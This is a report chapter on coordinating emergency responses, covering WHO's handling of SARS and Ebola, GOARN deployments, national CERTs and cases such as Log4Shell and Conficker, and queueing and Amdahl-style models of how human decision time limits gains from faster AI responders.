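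Health workers stopped SARS mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts; naming the virus had not stopped it. GOARN had sent 78 experts to China, Singapore and Vietnam by the time WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July.

Before the month of laboratory work, the disease had also spread for nearly four months without a global alert. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004), written by two WHO officials who took part, describes what happened. In late November 2002, a Canadian partner that monitors news media picked up reports of an influenza outbreak in China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it on 5 and 11 December. They replied on 12 December with a detailed report on 23 influenza viruses, all but one of an ordinary type, which reassured WHO. The report may well have been accurate, but in hindsight Guangdong Province seems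 to have had simultaneous outbreaks of influenza and SARS, and the report covered only influenza. China officially reported the pneumonia on 11 February and dated its start to 16 November.

### Ebola in 2014: late to detect, later to decide

In West Africa, the disease was already known to science and laboratories could test for it, yet the response was slower.

*Detection.* The first known patient, a toddler named Émile, fell ill in southern Guinea on 26 December 2013, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. *Understanding Ebola* describes the next few weeks. On 24 January, the head of the village health post reported five cases of severe, rapidly fatal diarrhoea. Local investigators suspected cholera, which is common in the area, and bacteria in the patients' samples seemed to confirm it. In early February, an infected relative carried the virus to the capital, Conakry. The health ministry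 called in WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organization, on 13 March. The two accounts differ on whether a French laboratory identified Ebola on 14 or 21 March, but WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare a public health emergency of international concern until 8 August, when the epidemic was already well established in several major cities. The declaration was the formal alarm available to her under the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's member states.

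A six-member independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reviewed WHO's response. In its preliminary report in May 2015, the panel said it was "still unclear" why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (quoted in Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). In its final report in July, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the panel said that WHO had failed to heed warnings from its own staff and from MSF, and had not challenged governments that did too little. WHO was still sensitive to accusations that it had been alarmist over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

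Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine convened a second panel, which published its findings that November in *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015). Ashish Jha of Harvard told the university's newspaper that the delay in sounding the alarm was the "most egregious failure".

The length of the decision delay depends on the starting date. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* counts from March, when, in its view, the outbreak already met the legal criteria for an emergency. That gives a delay of nearly five months. According to CMAJ's summary, the scale became clear only in May or June, which gives roughly two months. The longer figure is easier to support in hindsight. The two kinds of delay also reinforced each other, because a slow response left the region short of diagnostic capacity, and new cases then took longer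 to find.

GOARN could act without Chan's declaration, and by the time Mackenzie and colleagues finished their article in 2014, it had made 77 deployments to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. But the epidemic, which would reach 28,646 reported cases and 11,323 deaths, required treatment centres and thousands of staff that only governments and large agencies could supply. The United Nations eventually created a special mission for this purpose. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* reports that Stocking thought the mission had not worked well because it is difficult to set up a new system in the middle of a crisis.

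A network with one convener depends heavily on that convener's willingness to act, but partners who don't take orders are free to disagree. MSF was isolating patients and tracing contacts in Guinea before the laboratory result arrived, and it kept warning the world while WHO hesitated. If MSF had answered to a single commander who shared WHO's view, it might have had to wait.

### When every country needs its own experts

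COVID-19 was another kind of test for the network, because countries can lend experts more easily when an outbreak is elsewhere, and in 2020 it was everywhere. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024) covers WHO's Western Pacific Region, which stretches from China to the Pacific islands. GOARN made 24 deployments to the region in the first quarter of 2020 and two in the second, when governments closed their borders. Over the whole pandemic it sent 72 experts on 89 missions.

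Visas, cancelled flights, quarantine rules and positive COVID tests slowed the experts down. Many senior people couldn't leave their own countries' responses, so GOARN had to send some people with little international field experience. Partners also nominated people who did not meet the minimum requirements, perhaps because junior staff were keen for the experience. Missions grew longer as the emergency continued, which helped experts understand the place and earn the trust of local officials but ruled out anyone who could be away for only a few weeks.

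The Western Pacific Surveillance and Response Journal (2024) devoted a special issue to the network, which includes a survey of partners in WHO's Western Pacific and South-East Asia Regions. The researchers based their questionnaire on two online discussions in May 2022, which 66 people from Western Pacific partners attended. In July they sent it to 85 partner institutions, and 47 replied. Only 19 of the 47 said they could deploy someone immediately, and another 19 were unsure. Twenty-one had sent staff abroad through the network.

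The obstacles to deployment were mostly ordinary ones, such as contracts, money, slow internal approval, family commitments, routine work, and missions that lasted too long. Partners are supposed to keep paying the people they lend and to cover their work while they are away, but only 18 respondents listed continued pay among the ways they helped staff to deploy, and only 9 said they replaced absent staff. Fourteen had no such measures.

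The institutions that answered the survey were probably more engaged with GOARN than those that did not, and the researchers had to rely on their own reports of how ready they were. If none of the partners that did not respond was ready, the share able to deploy immediately would fall from 40 to 22 percent. The respondents also had more analysts than organizers to offer, much as the steering committee had found years before. Twenty-nine offered surveillance and risk assessment, ten coordination and planning, and two logistics.

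Thirty-one were interested in "virtual deployment", in which an expert helps from home. GOARN had already tried a version of this during the pandemic, when a senior expert remotely advised a team of two in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands.

### The network in 2026

Recent missions have been small and specific, including several that WHO lists in the Western Pacific. In 2025, a clinician remotely advised Mongolia on measles before GOARN sent support in person, and two epidemiologists went to Fiji to help with an HIV outbreak. In 2026, GOARN sent two clinical specialists and a laboratory specialist to help Pacific islands with dengue, and an immunization specialist to Vietnam.

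WHO presents the smaller teams as a sign of progress. In *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025), it says the network used to send many professionals across every field and now fills only critical gaps, because countries can do more for themselves. It gives the example of Uganda, where Mike Ryan went with one of the first GOARN teams in 2000. When he returned for another Ebola outbreak in 2025, he found much stronger national capacity.

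GOARN is now part of the Global Health Emergency Corps, WHO's framework for connecting countries' emergency workforces. These workforces stay based in their own countries, with regional and global links so that one country can help another. Salmon (2024), in *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce*, describes GOARN's contribution as finding and deploying experts during emergencies and building skills between emergencies. The Corps extends the network's original arrangement to more of the workforce while leaving each government in charge of its own response.

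WHO itself has become weaker. The United States, long its largest funder, gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. Argentina also announced that it would leave. In May 2025, member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed.

GOARN's partners are institutions, so an American university could in principle stay when its government leaves WHO. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would find it harder to stay because it is part of that government. The CDC supplied 38 of the 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific between 2000 and 2024, one fewer than WHO's regional office, the top contributor. WHO also needs staff to circulate requests, check offers and arrange travel, work that overloaded its administrators during the pandemic.

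### Which delays AI could shorten

The two outbreaks give a rough idea of where the time went.

| Interval | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| SARS: start of outbreak to China's official report | 87 | Two diseases at once; late reporting |
| SARS: official report to first global alert | 29 | Ruling out influenza; waiting for samples and cases elsewhere |
| SARS: start of joint laboratory work to proof of cause | 30 | False lead; growing the virus; infecting monkeys |
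| Ebola: first illness to WHO's announcement | 87 | Mistaken diagnosis; late call for help; distant laboratory |
| Ebola: announcement to emergency declaration | 138 | Decisions at WHO |

Faster analysis would have helped most in the first three months of the Ebola outbreak. Reports from Guinea often mentioned hiccups, which are common in Ebola but don't fit cholera or Lassa fever, the two diseases suspected locally. An AI service that read those reports might have noticed the mismatch weeks earlier and recommended an Ebola test. Someone would still have had to take blood from a patient and get it to a laboratory that could run the test.

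The search for the SARS virus would also go faster now. Modern sequencing and software could probably have identified a coronavirus in the first days and spared laboratories much of their work on metapneumovirus, but the monkeys infected to confirm that the virus caused SARS would have taken just as long to fall ill.

The early history of SARS is less encouraging. A partner's media monitoring picked up a signal in November, and WHO asked the Chinese government about it within about two weeks, but it lacked data from hospitals in Guangdong. WHO now uses AI to help scan public reports, but better scanning still can't provide hospital records that a government has not shared.

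Governments protect this kind of information deliberately. WHO used to send many GOARN partners a weekly list of the outbreaks it was trying to verify. WHO stopped sending it after the revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, because they required more confidentiality. The partners now have no privileged access to the confidential information that WHO shares with governments. An AI service supplied by a partner would presumably have the same limit.

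AI could take over some of the paperwork in a deployment, such as matching a request to a roster of experts and flagging applicants who lack the required experience before anyone reviews their offers. This might save days, but a hospital would still have to agree to release its best microbiologist during its own outbreak, and she would still need a visa.

An AI responder doesn't need a visa, and many copies can work in different countries at once. For analysis, this removes the travel delay and much of the shortage of experts. It doesn't help a ward that needs a nurse, and the government must still agree to let the service in. Some ministries may accept a foreign company's software more readily than a foreign team, but others will worry more about where the data goes.

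None of this addresses the longest interval in the table. WHO had the laboratory result and warnings from MSF and its own staff. A good forecast in May 2014 might have been harder to dismiss than a worried email, or WHO might have dismissed it too.

A central machine agent with the power to declare an emergency would probably have declared one sooner, but a declaration can hurt the affected country. The Ebola panel found that some countries had responded with measures that seriously disrupted travel and harmed the affected states politically, economically and socially. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) describes the rules on such measures as part of a political bargain, in which governments and WHO also have duties before and during an outbreak. A machine that declared emergencies too readily could also break this bargain, because governments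 that expect to lose flights and trade have good reason to report outbreaks late.

Governments could settle part of this in advance. The panel suggested an intermediate level of alert, short of a full emergency, which would let WHO respond to a warning it was unsure about. A state could also pre-authorize, before any outbreak, the admission of a laboratory team whenever two of its hospitals report unexplained deaths of the same kind.

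## Case studies of national computer emergency response teams

### The Morris worm and the first team

At about 8:30 in the evening on 2 November 1988, a graduate student used a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to release a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, an article written for the attack's thirtieth anniversary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counted slightly over 500 networks in the whole internet at the time.

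Programmers soon had fixes, but somebody had to check them, distribute them and answer questions from people who didn't understand what had happened. Two officials at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, did much of this themselves, and Claims Journal (2015) reports that they agreed they never wanted to do it again. In a confidential memo to the head of the agency, they proposed a team that would work around the clock in "acute situations" and serve as a focal point for prevention and coordination. One of them, William Scherlis, called the worm a tipping point, "when scale overtook trust", according to Communications of the ACM.

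On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and they agreed to start the team at the institute. The team later became the CERT Coordination Center.

One team couldn't serve every network, so other agencies and countries set up their own. A second worm, in October 1989, showed that these teams had trouble working together, and in 1990 they formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST holds meetings where people in different teams get to know each other and maintains shared standards, but it doesn't direct anyone's response. The standards include a scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws and a colour code for how widely a recipient may share a message. Common terms helped the Californian fire crews work together in much the same way. Most countries now have a national team,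 and European Union law requires every member state to have at least one.

### Warning people who own the computers

A national CERT can rarely give orders to the owners of the computers it tries to protect, so it mostly works out which reports are related, warns the people at risk and puts those who can help in touch with each other.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which houses the national response team, reports about 75,400 infected systems to internet providers every day, according to dpa-AFX's *Alltagsgeräte im Visier* (2026). That is 89 percent more than a year earlier. Most are household gadgets such as cheap television boxes, some of which left the factory with malware already installed. For each one, the provider has to identify and warn the customer, who then has to believe the warning and unplug the device. At this volume, machines must already do most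 of the detecting and sorting. Better detection would find more infected devices, but customers would still have to unplug them.

### Disclosing one flaw, step by step

National teams have more influence over flaws that attackers haven't found yet. They usually handle these through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes.

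In an invented case, a student in Utrecht discovers that a specially crafted message lets her control her thermostat from the street. The manufacturer ignores her emails, so she reports the flaw to the national CERT, including the software version and a short program that demonstrates the attack.

An analyst at the CERT then has to *validate* the report. He buys the same thermostat and uses her program to take control of it. Many reports end at this point, because the flaw is harmless or already known, or because somebody misread the manual.

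Next he looks for every affected vendor. The faulty code came from a small supplier, which also sold it to eleven other companies. One of them makes pumps for hospital drips. Another has gone out of business, but its products are still in thousands of homes.

They all need to agree on a publication date. The thermostat maker could be ready in two weeks. The pump maker wants six months because it has to test any change for patient safety, and the student would like to give a conference talk in ten weeks. The analyst can't give any of them orders, but he can threaten to publish. The CERT Coordination Center, for example, has a long-standing policy of publishing after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, with exceptions for unusual cases. He proposes 60 days and meanwhile helps the pump maker write instructions for hospitals on isolating the pumps.

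The vendors write and test the fix, and the student checks that her attack no longer works. The analyst obtains a CVE number, an identifier from a shared international catalogue, so that all the companies' announcements refer to the same flaw. On day 60 they publish together. Attackers can then compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, so owners need to install the fix quickly.

AI responders could plausibly reproduce the attack, search other products for the same code, and suggest a disclosure date. But the date affects whether thermostat owners or hospital patients bear more of the risk, and the companies have to agree to it voluntarily.

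Every extra vendor also makes the secret harder to keep. The real chances of a leak are unknown, but if each company had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, a group of ten would leak it about one time in ten, and a group of a hundred nearly two times in three.

### Log4Shell, a flaw with no customer list

Log4j is free software that other programs use to keep a record of what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other computers. Years later, people discovered that if an attacker typed a lookup instruction into a website's form and the site used Log4j to record the text, Log4j could fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

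An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported this flaw, later known as Log4Shell, to Apache on 24 November 2021. The fullest account of what followed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an inquiry for the US government. Apache judged it impractical to keep the flaw secret until everybody was ready, because so many products contained Log4j. Telling every vendor would have meant contacting thousands of companies, and nobody had a list of them.

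The volunteers discussed and wrote the fix on public web pages, as they did with all their code. They had a test version ready on 6 December. Three days later the engineer wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, where a Chinese security company had posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack. The company may have spotted the flaw by reading the test version, but the Board couldn't confirm this. Apache released the finished fix on 10 December, earlier than planned and sixteen days after the first report.

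One technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable computers within two hours of publication. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second. Some of this traffic came from security researchers, and defenders struggled to tell them apart from attackers. AI responders that search for vulnerable machines would add to the confusion unless they identified themselves. Other researchers found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three further upgrades before the end of December, so a team that had worked all weekend to install the initial upgrade had to start again. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for seventeen people.

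The few organizations that already knew where they used Log4j coped best. Keeping an inventory of where software is used is dull, continuous work that an AI responder could do well, provided the owner lets it see every system. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it found no authoritative figures. It expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

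### Two governments and the same flaw

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which acts as the national CERT of the United States, published a warning on 10 December. A week later it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. It had no such power over private companies, which could ignore the instructions.

China's government has more power over the people who learn about flaws. A regulation that took effect in 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba had notified the ministry on 13 December, nineteen days after its engineer told Apache. According to press reports, the ministry then penalized Alibaba. The Board found no official explanation, and the Chinese government didn't answer its question about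 a penalty.

The Board worried that such laws might let the Chinese government learn of serious flaws before anyone had fixed them. It also worried that researchers who saw Alibaba punished would stop reporting flaws to the people who could fix them. The Board was part of the US government, which also keeps some flaws secret for intelligence work. A legal duty to report can bring a coordinator more reports, but some of the best come from volunteers, who have to trust the coordinator with them.

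The power to order someone to report a flaw is also different from the power to order them to fix it. CISA could order some owners to make repairs. Under the Chinese reporting rule, the ministry would have learned of a flaw sooner, but that alone would not have fixed any servers.

### The Conficker Working Group

Responding to Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, required cooperation that no national team could have compelled. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

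Conficker linked the infected computers into a botnet, a network that its author could control remotely. Each day, every computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The author had to register only one of them to send instructions. But once researchers had worked out the formula, they could list the addresses for any future day and register them first.

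The people who could do this worked for many organizations, some of them rivals. Microsoft contacted Neustar, the company that ran addresses ending in .biz. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN said it had never received such a request before. The operators of .com, .org and .info also joined, as did antivirus companies, academics and the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that set up the mailing list. They pointed the registered addresses at their own servers and pooled the resulting data at Georgia Tech, which they could all accept as neutral.

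The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, is based on interviews with 15 members of the group. Members also reviewed the draft, so it mostly reflects the group's view of itself, though several of them insisted that it include the failures.

By 12 February 2009, the group had registered every address for the next ten days. The worm's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency. Some of them wanted court orders before they would block an address that already had an owner, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most agreed in the end, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

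In March, the group's members failed to register two or three addresses (the study gives both figures), and more infected computers switched to the new version. Nearly a million switched in total. On 8 April, another version began spreading directly between infected computers, which blocking addresses couldn't prevent. That version installed fake security software for a month.

Members considered their greatest success to be that the author never got full use of the botnet. All but one of those interviewed called this effort at least a qualified success. They were much harsher about the cleanup of infected computers, which one member called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected. Nobody knows what the author intended, so it is difficult to say how much damage the group prevented. Members thought a determined author would have found and used a gap in their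 list.

The technical analysis went smoothly, and registries learned to automate much of the blocking. Coordination and the law caused more trouble. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make major decisions, and some members feared that the malware's author was reading it. The members split into subgroups, which nearly everyone praised, but the subgroups didn't always tell each other what they were doing. Nobody could assign work, because volunteers who disliked their orders would quit. Several members thought that two or three paid staff could have kept track of the daily tasks. They would have been a very small integrating layer for so large a group, but they might have caught the missing addresses. One member described the US government's help as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

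China's registry, which has strong ties to its government, moved much faster than most. Once the authorities agreed, they shut down all the Chinese addresses on the list. Some analysts said they took over addresses that belonged to other people without checking them. Elsewhere, members researched each listed address that matched a real website, including one due in March that belonged to Southwest Airlines. The group took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and gave them back when the owners complained.

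Registering addresses in advance was close to a pre-authorized action. People decided what to block weeks or months before the infected computers tried to connect, so it didn't matter that the computers were faster. But this only worked while the group could predict which addresses the computers would try. When the malware's author changed the formula for generating them, people had to negotiate again, and when he stopped relying on addresses, their preparations were of little use.

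### Europe's networks and the 24-hour deadline

The European Union now has standing networks, so responders don't have to find one another first, as Conficker's opponents did. The CSIRTs Network connects the member states' national teams with CERT-EU, the team for the EU's own institutions, so technical staff can compare what they know about an attack. EU-CyCLONe, the cyber crisis liaison network, connects the officials who manage such crises in each country. If ransomware halted work at hospitals in four countries, the CSIRTs Network could establish that the attackers had used the same flaw in all of them. EU-CyCLONe would compare how badly each country was affected and prepare options for ministers. Neither network takes over command from the national authorities.

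The two networks depend on information from others, and companies mostly chose what to share with them until 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describe a move from voluntary sharing to legal requirements. Manufacturers must now report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The duty covers products ranging from apps to baby monitors, including those already on sale.

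The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

The 24 hours begin when a first assessment shows with sufficient certainty that the flaw is being exploited. Suppose a customer calls at 4:30 p.m. on Friday about devices that are leaking data, and an engineer confirms the attack at 6 p.m. The early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Saturday and the full notification by 6 p.m. on Monday. But the law doesn't require weekend staff. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, if the message arrives after business hours and nobody notices it, the 24 hours don't begin.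 Attackers may therefore gain two days over a weekend.

A manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national team in the country where the company mainly makes decisions about product security, and that team shares it with others. A company with headquarters in Dublin and engineers in Munich would probably report to the German team. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) warns that a company that picks the wrong country may have to submit again. The receiving team can delay sharing a report on security grounds, for instance because publicity would help attackers before a fix exists.

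National market surveillance authorities, not the teams that receive the reports, punish companies that fail to send them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of global revenue. Keeping the jobs separate may help a national team stay on good terms with the companies it has to work with.

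The rules would have done little to speed up the first warning about Log4Shell, because Apache learned from public posts that attackers were using the flaw, at about the same time as everyone else. But hundreds of companies might then have reported the same flaw to the national teams within a day or two, because the duty to report also covers flaws in components that a manufacturer got from somebody else. An AI responder that recognized the duplicates would be useful, but a coordinator would still have to decide which company needed help first.

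In the first two months, national teams seem to have published almost nothing about what they received. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notice confirms that the duties have begun but gives no count. The BSI's latest annual report covers the year to mid-2026, before the duties took effect, but it shows why governments want early warnings. ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* (2026) quotes the German interior minister as saying that in 2024 organizations had an average of 61 days to close a known flaw before attackers used it, and only eight in the second quarter of 2026.

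Many of them take longer than eight days. In an ENISA survey, 45 percent of companies that manage IT services for other organizations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). AI systems are also finding flaws faster, so there will be more to patch. Some providers of critical services may have to install patches automatically because internal approval takes too long, although an automatic update can break a system. A manufacturer could meet every deadline in the new law while its customers are still open to attack in the spring.

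### The three structures compared

| | Incident Command System | GOARN | National CERTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A commander directs everyone assigned to the incident | WHO coordinates but commands neither partners nor governments | Usually none over owners; some can give orders to government agencies |
| Membership | Whichever agencies respond | Over 310 institutions | Official teams, working with vendors, researchers and owners |
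| Normal decision time | A new plan every 12 to 24 hours; tactical changes at once | A weekend to recruit the SARS laboratories; months to declare the Ebola emergency | Hours for a warning; weeks for a disclosure date |
| Typical failure | People who have not trained together can't coordinate | WHO or a government decides too late | Owners don't install a fix that exists |

Computer attacks move faster than fires or epidemics, yet the coordinators who deal with them have very little power over the people who must act. Giving national CERTs the authority of an incident commander would help when a company knows about a flaw but puts off fixing it. It would have helped less with Log4j, because many owners didn't know they had it. An order to patch at once could also stop a hospital's computers. China's handling of the Conficker addresses suggests that authority saves time, but that mistakes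 made with it may harm other people.

The table also gives some idea of where faster AI responders would help. An incident commander who learns that the wind is about to turn can move her crews within minutes, so an earlier forecast helps her a lot. A CERT analyst who learns of a flaw a day earlier can send the warning a day earlier, but he then has to wait for thousands of system owners to act on it. If AI services find ten times as many flaws, those owners will have ten times as many warnings to read.

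## Formal models of how much people can coordinate

The CERT analyst in the thermostat case had 60 days to get a dozen companies to agree on one publication date. If AI services find flaws ten times as fast, he'll have ten such cases at once, and beyond some number of cases he can't give each one enough attention. Researchers who study robots and queues can roughly estimate that number with models simple enough to work out on paper.

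### How many machines one person can direct

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can direct at once without their performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. Then

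fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an AI responder can work alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of a coordinator's attention, it takes up a fifth of her time, so she can direct five. The number one person can direct is called the fan-out. A car needs its driver almost constantly, so its fan-out is about one.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. An operator can leave a slow robot alone for longer than a fast one, but the slow one gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagined a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gained nothing.

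Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, split it into four parts: checking all the robots to see which one needs help, recalling what that one was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Wood also found that people intervened earlier than they had to, turning a robot round when they saw it heading for a dead end, or giving it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. A coordinator who distrusts her responders, perhaps with good reason, will have a lower fan-out than their abilities allow.

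The original formula leaves out waiting. Two machines may need help at the same moment, or a machine may need help without anyone noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of delay. (A machine also waits while the operator thinks, but they counted that as interaction time.) Their version is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

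With two minutes of waiting, the coordinator in the example can direct three responders instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation where 12 people each supervised four military drones. Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. Most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. The smallest reduction, 36 percent, came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

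People already run several AI agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that nearly 29 percent of a group of users at the company had at some point managed five or more agents simultaneously. This figure doesn't show how well they did it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the supervisor's problem as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. That fits the drone operators' trouble with things they had missed.

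A bigger reason to treat fan-out as an upper limit is that studies of it, such as Crandall and Cummings (2007), commonly assume that the robots do independent tasks. An emergency response needs a coordinator because its tasks depend on each other.

### A queue for one person's attention

Queueing theory gives a way to calculate the waiting time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to people who review the output of AI systems. The average wait before a person starts on a request is

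wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + v) / 2 × average handling time

Load is the share of her time that the requests take up. The variability v is the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their average. It is zero if every request takes equally long.

Suppose one coordinator handles requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Each takes her two minutes on average, so she can clear 30 an hour, but some take far longer than others (v is 1).

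At 24 requests an hour, her load is 0.8. The average wait is 0.8/0.2 × 1 × 2 = 8 minutes. Handling the request takes another 2 minutes, so a decision takes 10 minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

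When requests rise from 24 to 28.5 an hour, the workload grows by less than a fifth but the delay quadruples. This happens because random arrivals leave the coordinator idle at some moments and overloaded at others, and she can't use the idle time to handle later requests. The closer she is to full capacity, the longer she takes to recover from each rush. At 36 requests an hour, the backlog grows by six every hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

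Decisions would come sooner, on average, if requests varied less in how long they took. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average time to a decision would be 6 minutes at 24 requests an hour and 21 minutes at 28.5. The ceiling would still be 30 requests an hour.

### Ten coordinators and the people above them

If the responders were ten times faster, they would send 240 requests an hour. Ten coordinators who each took 24 an hour would bring the average back to ten minutes.

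The ten coordinators could make decisions much faster by sharing one queue. If any coordinator could take any request, the average time to a decision would fall to about 2.4 minutes, because no request would wait for a busy coordinator while another sat idle. But each would have to know what the other nine had just decided. Otherwise, one might send a hospital the antivirals that another had promised to a neighbouring town.

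Somebody therefore has to settle conflicts between the coordinators. The usual recommendation in incident command is about five subordinates per supervisor, so ten coordinators need two supervisors, and the supervisors need a chief.

If coordinators pass up a tenth of their requests, each supervisor gets 12 an hour. These are the hard ones and take four minutes each, so the supervisor's load is also 80 percent and the average time to a decision is 20 minutes. A quarter of the requests that reach supervisors involve both teams and go on to the chief, who receives six an hour and needs eight minutes for each. The chief's load is therefore 80 percent too, and the decision takes another 40 minutes on average. A request that reaches the chief takes 70 minutes in total on average, though nobody is overloaded. Most requests are never passed up, but conflicts between specialists are the most likely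 to be, and settling them is a large part of the integrating layer's purpose.

Adding people can also slow everyone down. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the time that n people with AI agents need to finish a job as a sum of three parts. Each person's share of the work takes less time as n grows, but keeping everyone's intentions consistent and fitting their output together both take more. Faster agents increase the time spent fitting output together, because each person then has more output from the others to absorb.

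In Liang's example, agents cut the human work to a tenth and multiply each person's output by ten. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the time to finish falls only from 100 units to 55. Liang chose these numbers for illustration, so they are not evidence about any real team. The example shows how a response could still take more than half as long as before, even with much faster machines and far less human work per task.

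### The limit on speeding up the rest

The best-known limit of this kind goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. The computer designer Gene Amdahl was writing about machines with many processors, but the reasoning applies to any process in which only some of the steps get faster. If h is the share of the time that human decisions take, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

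speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a response lasts 100 minutes, with 20 minutes of human decisions and 80 minutes of work by AI responders. Making the responders ten times faster would cut their part to 8 minutes and the total to 28, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the responders were instant, the human decisions would still take 20 minutes, so speeding up the responders can't make the whole response more than five times faster.

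After the tenfold improvement, people account for 20 of the remaining 28 minutes. Halving their time would cut the total to 18 minutes, while a second tenfold improvement to the responders would cut it only to just under 21.

Anthropic expects to meet this limit in its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will hold up AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says it has already run into Amdahl's law.

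In real work, some steps run in parallel, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out about hardware design. The longest chain of steps that depend on each other sets the total time. If the coordinator decides on a public warning while the laboratory is still sequencing samples, her decision may add no time. A faster service may also save no time if its result would have waited for the next planning meeting anyway. So h should be the human share of the longest chain, which could be much smaller or larger than the human share of all the hours worked.

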